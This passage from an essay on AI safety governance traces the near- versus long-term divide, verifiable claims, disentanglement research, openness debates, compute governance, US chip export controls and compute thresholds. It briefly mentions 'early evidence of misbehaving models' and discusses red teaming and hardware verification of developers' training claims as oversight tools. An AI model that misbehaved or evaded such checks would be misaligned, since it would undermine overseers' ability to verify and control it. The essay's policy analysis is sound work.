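AI ethics scholars made the same complaint in return. Baum quotes Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called worries about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today." The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

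Several researchers tried to end the quarrel between people working on AI's current harms and people worried about the long term. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide a mistake. They argued that those worried about the long term should pay attention to the short term, because policies and collaborations developed for today's problems could strongly affect what happens later. People working on current harms could also use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

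In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme. For example, today's algorithms could entrench inequality for generations, which is a long-term effect of a near-term system. The labels also led people to talk past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni challenged Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on such risks today.

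Stix and Maas proposed that people working on AI policy use "incompletely theorized agreements", a concept from constitutional law in which people agree on what to do despite disagreeing about the fundamental reasons. Someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about extinction could support the same policy project. Ethics principles had mostly produced agreement on abstract values among people who still disagreed about what to do.

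Stix and Maas also warned that policymakers might come to treat a divided field as a set of competing interest groups. They pointed to nanotechnology, where a public feud between two scientists in 2003 reduced a complicated subject to a caricature. Their appeal did not end the dispute over AI. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) were still calling for a more productive dialogue two years later. Most of the people trying to bridge the divide worked at Oxford and Cambridge institutes close to the safety community, so most offers of cooperation came from one side.

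### Toward claims that outsiders can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) tried to move past principles. Its 59 authors included Stix, Prunkl and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had written about the divide, and staff from OpenAI, Google, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Partnership on AI. The report described the lists of principles as a welcome first step, but said that they were not binding, that it was often unclear what they required, and that outsiders could not tell whether a developer was following them. It noted that people trust aircraft because of the technologies, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than because of manufacturers' publicity.

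"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed an alternative to principles: verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough that evidence could show them to be false. Under the Asilomar principle that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, a developer may want to comply but fear that its rivals are cheating, and it has no way to find out. If each company instead makes specific claims about its safety practices and an outside auditor can check them, a cautious company has less reason to fear that caution will make it lose the race.

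Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations for building such checks. Some concern institutions, such as third-party audits and "red teaming", in which people look for ways to misuse or break a system. Others concern software, such as audit trails that record how a system was built and how it behaved. The hardware proposals include measuring precisely how much computing power a single project uses, and public funding for the computing power academics need to test companies' claims. They acknowledge that nobody can verify every important claim, and that governments would still have to give developers the right incentives.

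### Why favor moved on

The safety community moved away from principles mainly because it learned that agreed words would not shape conduct without anyone to enforce them. No event between 2016 and 2020 made this true. Research on codes of ethics in other fields had given reasons for doubt long before Asilomar, and the lists themselves plainly contained no means of checking compliance. The timing is also evidence that the change was not just a matter of fashion. Brundage and some of his co-authors held the workshop behind their report in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its principles, so they were already looking for something better while principles were still gaining support.

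The rise of principles owed much to fashion. Dozens of organizations published similar lists within about three years, despite little evidence that such lists worked, and companies could improve their reputations by publishing them at almost no cost. Changed circumstances played a smaller part in the decline. The Asilomar principles had already done much to make long-term risk respectable, so another list would have added little for people who had wanted principles mainly for that purpose.

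The community's lesson was also fairly narrow. Brundage and colleagues replaced vague promises with checkable ones, but these were still voluntary, as were the company scaling policies that came later. People also continue to write principles. In April 2026 a conference at Asilomar produced a new set, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published that June in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. The Future of Life Institute, however, has turned to demanding laws. In 2017 it asked that superintelligence serve widely shared ideals, and in 2025 it called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

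## Disentanglement: research before advocacy

While companies and governments were drafting principles, some of the safety community's own specialists argued that nobody yet knew enough to recommend much else. Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy program at the Future of Humanity Institute and had recruited its staff for more than a year, made this case in detail in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). He coined the term "disentanglement research" for work in areas where the core concepts, questions and methods are still undefined, and where the questions are so tangled together that nobody knows how to divide them into pieces a specialist could study. An economist can estimate how much a tax on chips would raise, but whether AI progress should be faster or slower is a tangled question, because the answer depends on who is ahead, how hard alignment is and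 what counts as progress.

### The case for waiting

Flynn began with how little anyone knew about the right direction for policy. He thought it was unclear whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up a national AI laboratory, or make developers pay for accidents even when nobody was negligent. He also thought ordinary rules of thumb might not help. He had heard thoughtful people give at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and government regulation might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be good.

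He also thought mistakes would be hard to undo. Advocates who have just won a law will struggle to get the opposite one passed, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. He therefore thought people should wait on most policy questions "until the overall strategic picture is clear".

This advice makes sense only if research can supply the picture. Flynn expected that untangling the big questions would produce narrower ones, that specialists would answer those, and that policy recommendations would follow. But he believed very few people could do this. He had tried and failed himself, and the only sign of talent he knew of was having done it well before. He therefore advised most other people, however able, to build skills, seek positions of influence, especially in the US government, and be ready to mobilize at short notice. He made exceptions for managers, whom the institute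 badly needed, and for experts in subjects such as Chinese politics and forecasting.

Flynn thought only three recommendations to governments were already safe to make: fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, joint government research projects in neutral countries. Miles Brundage, then a colleague at the institute, replied that such projects might leak information and politicize the issue, and that governments could instead subsidize developers who accept inspections.

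Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* also ranked research above advocacy because there were so few good proposals to promote. But he wanted answers urgently, since solutions take time to carry out and some questions are easier to settle before people's views and interests become fixed.

### An example: should AI research be open?

Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) reported that the safety community disagreed about how much AI labs should publish. OpenAI had made openness part of its brand, and its co-founder Elon Musk argued that the best defense against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) shows how to disentangle such a dispute skillfully.

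He first distinguishes kinds of openness. A lab can publish its source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and it can share some of these while keeping others secret. In the near term, he argues, openness mostly helps existing techniques spread cheaply, which is good on balance. For the long term, he considers what he calls the control problem (getting advanced AI to do what its designers intend) and the political problem (getting whoever holds such AI to use it for the common good).

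He then considers how openness might affect each problem. It could speed up AI development, but he expects that effect to be modest. He worries more that it could make the race closer. If a developer needs six extra months to make a finished system safe, it could take that time with a year's lead, but with a month's lead it would fall behind a rival that skips the work. A closer race also makes it less likely that one small group will capture all of AI's benefits, so openness may worsen the control problem while easing part of the political one. Openness also lets outsiders look for dangers. Bostrom thinks their help could matter more for safety than for capabilities, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.

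Having separated these effects, Bostrom judges each kind of openness. Sharing safety techniques looks good at every stage. Openness about goals also generally looks good, since rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush. Sharing code and science is probably good while advanced AI is far off but dangerous when it is close, because the leading developer may then need its lead. A lab could publish now and stop later, but then nobody would have reason to trust it to share advanced AI.

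Part of the disagreement is about values. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who care mainly about those alive today and expect superintelligence to extend lives have a reason to want it soon. Those who give future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding extinction.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) addressed a narrower question: whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than it helps those trying to stop them. In February 2019 OpenAI had held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of that decision borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers publish software flaws so that others can fix them.

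Shevlane and Dafoe asked what attackers and defenders each gain when research is published. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to apply the research but not to do it themselves. Defenders gain only if a remedy exists and can spread. A software company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. But when criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which a software update can't change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security.

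These two papers split one argument about openness into separate decisions about papers, code and trained models. A lab still could not use them to decide whether to release a particular system. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth, and Bostrom called his conclusions preliminary. Even good disentanglement research may give policymakers better questions without giving them a recommendation.

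### An agenda, a theory of impact and a funder's doubts

Very few people were doing this work. Allan Dafoe led the Centre for the Governance of AI, a group within the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he said the group had almost a dozen people. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) grouped possible research topics into the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and the ideal institutions for governing it. He asked readers to imagine that a leading lab expects to develop superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion and military strategy within 6 to 24 months, and to consider what the lab should do and what governments should already have arranged.

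Dafoe warned that the agenda could feel like a "firehose" of questions. He gave no strong advice on which to answer first because he wanted researchers to specialize according to their strengths. That was reasonable guidance for a new field, but it didn't help people waiting to learn which policy to support.

Two years later, Dafoe's *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020) gave a different reason to do the research. Under what he calls the product model, research is valuable because it answers a specific question, as when vaccine research yields a vaccine. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes instead from the expertise, contacts and credibility that researchers acquire, and from the growth of the field. He thought that any plan written many years in advance for the international control of AI was "almost guaranteed to fail", but that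 people would learn a great deal by trying to write one.

Dafoe drew an analogy to nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But when governments tried to agree on such control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the quirks of a few officials. Nobody could have planned for these in 1913, so Dafoe wanted adaptable experts whom decision-makers already trusted.

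Flynn had expected the strategic picture to become clear, but in Dafoe's theory, researchers would be useful even if it never did. That makes his theory more robust but also harder to test, because research can count as training even if it doesn't answer any questions.

*Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), by Luke Muehlhauser, who led that work at Open Philanthropy, explained that the foundation supported few specific policies because it was unclear which would help. Muehlhauser was looking for "intermediate goals", such as a new regulation, that would clearly improve the outcome of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or they might shift development to countries with lower safety standards. He called not knowing whether the effect would be positive or negative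 "sign uncertainty".

He showed with an example why this matters more than an ordinary risk of failure. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. Now suppose it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but each unit of benefit now costs twice as much. If the chance of harm rises to 40%, the expected value falls to zero. Open Philanthropy therefore paid mostly for research, scholarships, career support and advice to governments, along with work toward a few goals it thought were clearly good, such as better methods for ensuring that advanced AI systems are safe.

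A year later, in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser reported that after hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of the field he had found "very little consensus" on which goals would do more good than harm, and possibly less than a few years earlier. He and others had tried to get more clarity, with small gains at best. He suggested that people build credibility for an "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which the most important decisions might be made. He guessed that if this period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

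### Objections to waiting

Critics answered Flynn in the comments on his post. One argued that AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and that people understand such complex institutions from the bottom up. The commenter wrote that if ten smart effective altruists theorized about the medical establishment, an experienced insider could refute them in minutes. On this view, people should work inside institutions to learn how they behave, not to wait for instructions.

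Flynn had already asked for people with high-level policy experience, and by 2021 Muehlhauser was advising would-be strategists to work in a government or a leading AI lab first. The objection has limits, since no insider has experience of superintelligence. But it applies well to the openness debate, where Shevlane and Dafoe made progress partly because they had a real case to study and could interview developers who had released similar models.

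Other commenters asked how to tell who was good at disentanglement research. Flynn had said that good work was easy to recognize once finished, but his only example was Bostrom. One reader asked for three examples and a list of open questions. Another proposed a short essay test that people could take in an afternoon. Flynn replied by comparing the work to very good analytic philosophy and naming Thomas Schelling on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase in economics. A beginner can't learn much from those comparisons. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher who commented on Flynn's draft, gave a more usable target. He described a classification of the ways AI might develop, detailed enough for someone to say that a policy helps in scenarios A and B but not in C.

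Without an outside test, the field had to rely on the judgment of a small group. Flynn cited a "wide consensus" against premature proposals, but the people whose work supported it also read each other's drafts. Flynn thanked Dafoe, Brundage and Muehlhauser for comments. Bostrom thanked Flynn and the same three in his openness paper, and Dafoe thanked Bostrom, Flynn, Brundage and Muehlhauser in his agenda. They had influenced each other's work, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been among strangers.

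Much of the reasoning also stayed private. In 2021, a commenter told Muehlhauser that hardly anyone seemed to be working on intermediate goals. He replied that people had done a fair amount of unpublished work, but that it usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already lean toward its conclusions. Outsiders could not correct that work or build on it.

The most practical objection was that waiting has drawbacks. A commenter with what he called an inside vantage point noted that China had just published a national AI strategy and that Washington think tanks were hiring. He argued that if careful people made no proposals, less careful people would make them and gain lasting influence by being first. He added that early mistakes might be easier to correct than later ones. Another reader doubted that the picture would ever be clear enough and suggested trying policies and learning from the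 results. Flynn's best reply was the point in his original post that some early mistakes are very hard to undo. The first commenter conceded that nobody could be sure which actions were reversible, and proposed research on that too.

### Why the waiting ended

Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", without an explanation. Three years after he wrote it, a reader asked whether disentanglement research had made progress, and got no answer.

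Muehlhauser's change of course is better documented. In April 2023, he recalled his earlier doubts in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* and wrote that "much has changed since then". His 12 goals included licenses for developers of frontier models, mandatory safety tests and tracking of advanced chips. He cautioned that none had received enough scrutiny and that they could do more harm than good. He shared them because many people were asking him for ideas after recent advances in AI.

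So research had helped in places, but the questions had not been answered to the standard Flynn set. In 2021 Muehlhauser counted studies of the semiconductor supply chain among the most informative work in the field, and control of computing power became the first concrete lever. A survey of the field in 2022 and 2023 also asked people which intermediate goals they supported. But in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a later retrospective for Open Philanthropy, Berger and Oehlsen mostly describe changes in the world: rapid technical progress, wider agreement about the worst risks, early evidence of misbehaving models, and governments' interest in AI after ChatGPT. They still report substantial uncertainty, and now favor trying different theories of change and adapting, much as Flynn's critic had suggested in 2017.

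Changed circumstances were therefore the main reason the community stopped waiting. It had also learned that disentanglement was slower than Flynn hoped, but that lesson was not enough by itself, since Muehlhauser knew it in 2021 and still told people to prepare for later. By 2023, staying silent did more harm because governments were going to act on somebody's advice. Critics had warned of this harm in 2017 and were partly right even then. But one of them admitted that Washington policymakers had paid little attention to AlphaGo, DeepMind's celebrated Go-playing program, so waiting probably did less harm in 2017 than it did after ChatGPT.

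A related argument persists in *Radical Optionality* (2026), where Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they build up their capacity to act. Flynn asked advocates to prepare until they knew what to request, whereas Winter and Bullock are already asking governments to prepare.

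## Control of computing power and chip exports

Compute governance uses control over computing power to influence who develops AI, how fast and under what rules. It gave the field something concrete to work on while most strategic questions were still open, because a government can count chips and stop them at a border without deciding how hard alignment is.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) distinguishes three uses of compute in AI governance. Visibility means seeing who is building what. Cloud companies could have to report their largest customers, or governments could keep an international register of AI chips. Allocation means influencing who gets compute, whether by giving academics time on a public supercomputer or by keeping chips from a rival country. Enforcement means using the hardware to make people obey rules. For example,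 engineers could build chips that connect to only a limited number of others, or that need several parties' approval before a very large training run.

Export controls are a form of allocation. The safety community also wanted visibility and enforcement, which would let outsiders check developers' claims about safety.

### From a trend line to a program

*AI and Compute*, published by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI in May 2018, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, compared with about sixfold if it had doubled every two years. Developers had achieved most of this growth by buying more chips and running them together, which is expensive and hard to hide. That same year, Tim Hwang wrote one of the first papers on what this meant for governance.

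Much of the next work came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2020, Ben Buchanan, a researcher there, described AI as a "triad" of data, algorithms and compute. His colleague Saif Khan mapped the semiconductor supply chain and looked for points where the United States and its allies could restrict it. Lennart Heim and others at the Centre for the Governance of AI then worked on how regulators might use compute to oversee developers in any country, including their own.

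The 2024 paper combined these ideas. Its 19 authors, who included OpenAI staff and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, disagreed considerably about which of the mechanisms it described would be desirable.

### The case for controlling compute

The argument begins with the observation that models tend to improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. The most capable general-purpose models should therefore come from the few developers with the largest clusters. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as a specialized military model that is dangerous despite needing little compute.

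Compute must also be something a government can control, and Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make it so:

- **Detectability.** A frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts, as much as more than 20,000 American homes.
- **Excludability.** A chip can be in only one place, and its seller can refuse a customer. Anyone who has a trained model or an algorithm can copy it endlessly.
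- **Quantifiability.** An inspector can work out a run's training compute from its hardware, which is also what makes legal thresholds in FLOP possible.
- **Supply chain concentration.** A handful of companies dominate several essential steps in making AI chips, and nobody can replace them quickly.

Together these properties show that a government could control compute. The separate premise that it would use this control to prevent a catastrophe turned out to be weak.

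### From lithography machine to data center

Nvidia designs most leading AI chips, using software from a few mostly American suppliers. A factory then uses a lithography machine to print the circuits onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes lithography machines that use it.

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to make most of the world's leading AI chips. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and feeds it data quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of this memory. TSMC or a contractor joins the processor and memory in a single package, then other companies assemble the packages into servers and install them in data centers. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that manufacturing, packaging and memory have all struggled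 to keep up with demand.

The United States makes few of these chips, but it has leverage over the factories that do. American companies supply much of the equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers of a chip, and ASML builds the light source for its machines in California. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC therefore needs US permission to sell certain chips to China, and it could lose access to essential tools if it refused to comply. The US has less power over the equipment itself, since Japan and the Netherlands also make machines that China wants. Both countries adopted their own controls in 2023 after American pressure.

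### US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, began requiring licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. Nvidia slowed the connections on its two best chips and legally sold the slower versions to Chinese customers as the A800 and H800.

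BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test. It also required licenses for sales to companies headquartered in China, including their offices in other countries. Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory that makes it good at running trained models.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip export licensing to the whole world. Eighteen close allies would have had almost free access to chips and most other countries would have faced caps, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. Companies and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS formally rescinded most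 of it only in November 2026.

The Trump administration also loosened controls on China. After stopping sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, it allowed them again that summer. In December, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The next month, BIS published a rule that capped shipments of each chip to China at half the volume sold to American users and required buyers to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

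China then withheld approval for large-scale imports of the H200 chips that the US had cleared for export, and by November 2026 about 600,000 of them were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter.

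Two days later a new rule took effect against Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. It requires a license to supply chips to any data center that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with Chinese headquarters. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives

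1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The rule also requires licenses for sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

Congress is preparing to go further. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding three chip restrictions to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). None of the three was law as of December 4.

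### Whose policy was it?

The safety community helped staff the effort. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. He moved to the White House in 2021, and Buchanan and Khan also took posts in the Biden administration. CSET had published detailed maps of the supply chain before the 2022 controls, so officials already had a worked-out option available.

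But officials had their own reasons, and some of them came first. The first Trump administration began pressing the Dutch government in 2018, before CSET existed, to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but must now keep as large a lead as possible. A few weeks later, BIS justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military decisions and surveillance. BIS (2026) calls the hardware covered by the latest rule "super intelligence" chips, but the stated aim is again to protect national security, this time by stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions.

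The AI safety community probably made the chip export controls earlier and better targeted than they would otherwise have been, but it is much less likely to have caused them. A government can want to limit a rival military's computing power without fearing human extinction, and the controls kept expanding under officials who had no ties to the community.

### DeepSeek as a test

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it had released the month before. The company reported training V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

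Many people concluded that the export controls had failed. They reasoned that if a company with inferior chips could come close to the frontier, clever engineering could replace the hardware that the United States was withholding.

Defenders of the controls answered that Nvidia had designed the H800 to get around the 2022 rule and had sold it legally until BIS closed the gap, so DeepSeek's success showed that the first rule was badly drafted. The $5.6 million also covered only the final training run and left out earlier experiments, staff and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. A company with more chips can also use the same efficient methods to train a better model. Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, argued that month that the controls mattered more than ever, because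 they might decide whether the United States alone or both the United States and China had the most powerful AI.

Both sides had a point because they were judging the controls by different goals. An official who wants China to stay behind cares about the gap between the United States and China. Better algorithms help both countries, so a shortage of chips can preserve the gap even as Chinese models improve. Someone who fears a particular dangerous capability cares about when anyone acquires it. If the compute needed for that capability falls threefold each year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Export controls can delay a developer with few chips, but they can't permanently prevent it from acquiring the capability.

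DeepSeek was worse news for the safety community than for the officials. More compute still made models more capable, but DeepSeek showed how quickly the amount of compute at which regulators must start watching can fall. DeepSeek also published its models for anyone to download, and export controls on chips cannot recall them.

### Smuggling, rental and Chinese chips

Individual chips are harder to track than large data centers, which are easy to see from a satellite, because a chip fits in a suitcase. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. That is about a million chips if each one, with its share of the supporting equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts. This is one firm's estimate of a hidden trade, but even a quarter of that amount would be enough for several very large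 clusters.

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting them abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International and similar firms filled data centers in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies. Because the chips stayed outside China, restrictions on where they could be shipped did little to stop Chinese companies from using them.

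Enforcement was slow for political as well as technical reasons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed while the Commerce Department stood in the way. The Treasury and the National Security Council eventually wrote the November rule themselves, which a former official quoted by TechSpot called unprecedented. BIS had also issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) in May to clarify that foreign branches of Chinese companies needed licenses, two and a half years after introducing that requirement.

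Chinese chipmaking threatens the controls more slowly but perhaps more seriously. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which raises costs and ruins more chips. Huawei still sells AI processors in large numbers, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that domestic chips had come to dominate the Chinese market by August 2026. That share does not show that China makes enough chips, or good enough ones, to match American developers. AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies still face growing demand for computing power while Beijing limits imports to reduce dependence on the United States. Washington's leverage weakens if China is willing to accept a shortage of computing power while its own industry grows.

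### Do controls feed a race?

Critics also object that the controls damage relations between the United States and China. An open attempt to hold China back gives Beijing a reason to build its own supply chain and to distrust any American proposal for joint limits. It also gives American companies an excuse to hurry, since the government has declared that staying ahead is vital. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow 2026) describes China's protest when Congress moved to put the new measures into the defense bill. China also has leverage through its exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and chipmaking equipment. It announced sweeping controls on these exports in October 2025 and suspended them after the Trump–Xi summit.

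Defenders of export controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It created a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its 2015 industrial plan. They also argue, as Bostrom did in 2017, that a comfortable lead leaves time for safety work.

This second reply depends on how American companies use their lead. If they use it only to go faster, safety researchers gain no extra time, and none of the controls requires a company to slow down. The critics' suggestion that selling chips would make the race less intense is weaker. The United States approved H200 sales to China in 2026, and China restricted them anyway. But by then, years of controls had given China good reason to doubt that the supply would last, so the episode can't show what it would have done without the controls.

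### Checks built into chips

Verifying where chips are would make smuggling them harder. In the simplest method, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers. That rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested. The method also fails if someone extracts the key, and it doesn't show who is renting the chip or what they are training.

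The Chip Security Act, one of the bills in the defense package, would require exported AI chips to have some way of detecting diversion. Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that they could carry out the bill's tracking measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not respond to requests for comment. Still, the basic method for checking a chip's location uses ordinary cryptography and network timing, so it looks close to ready, at least against smugglers who can't tamper with the chip.

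However, the bill may not require them. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead, and that smugglers who know when an inspector is coming can prepare. The version Rehman quotes, which a House committee passed in March 2026, also gives the department up to a year to impose any requirement.

Checking what a chip is doing is much harder. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. An inspector could then rerun short stretches of the training to check whether the developer had described it truthfully. Such a system might one day let rival governments verify that each is obeying a limit on training, without handing over their models. It would need secure hardware in most of the world's large clusters, and a way to account for older chips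 without it. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some compute mechanisms were already in pilots while others still needed fundamental research. Location checks have since come closer to use because they help enforce export controls, whereas no government has yet needed to verify a training limit.

### Why enthusiasm cooled

The community has narrowed its hopes for compute governance but has not given up on it. Around 2023, compute seemed like a possible basis for a full system of oversight, in which governments would know about every dangerous training run and could stop it. By late 2026, governments had set up many of the controls needed to keep chips from China but very little of the rest of that system. Proposals for pacing AI development, some of which would limit the share of compute that companies use for capabilities research, still depend on outsiders being able to measure compute.

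The community's view changed mostly because it learned more about the controls. Chinese companies could rent chips abroad from the start, so denying them computing power was always harder than it looked to people who watched only shipments. Sastry and colleagues had listed evasion and algorithmic progress as risks in February 2024, and DeepSeek and Megaspeed showed how much those risks mattered. The larger lesson was that the officials in charge of the controls wanted national advantage, as they had openly said in 2022. Supporters who expected the controls to grow into safety oversight had been wrong about those motives from the start.

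Circumstances also changed. A new US administration dropped the diffusion rule and allowed sales to China of chips that its predecessor had withheld, while Beijing began rejecting hardware it had once been eager to buy. Fashion probably had little to do with the decline in support for compute controls, since critics could name the premises that had failed. It may have contributed more to the earlier rise in support, when the 2022 controls made compute look like the only lever governments were willing to use.

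## Compute thresholds in law

Governments use chip controls to decide who can buy computing power. They use compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply, to decide which AI models to examine. The two best-known thresholds are 10^26 FLOP, in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and 10^25 FLOP, in the European Union's 2024 AI Act.

The executive order required companies to tell the government about training runs above its compute threshold and to share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. In the EU, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report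 serious incidents.

### Estimating training compute

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the training text, the computer first runs the model to predict what comes next. This takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So

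training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is almost four times the EU's line and a little over a third of the American one.

An inspector can check the answer against the hardware, but has to allow for the time that chips spend waiting for data.

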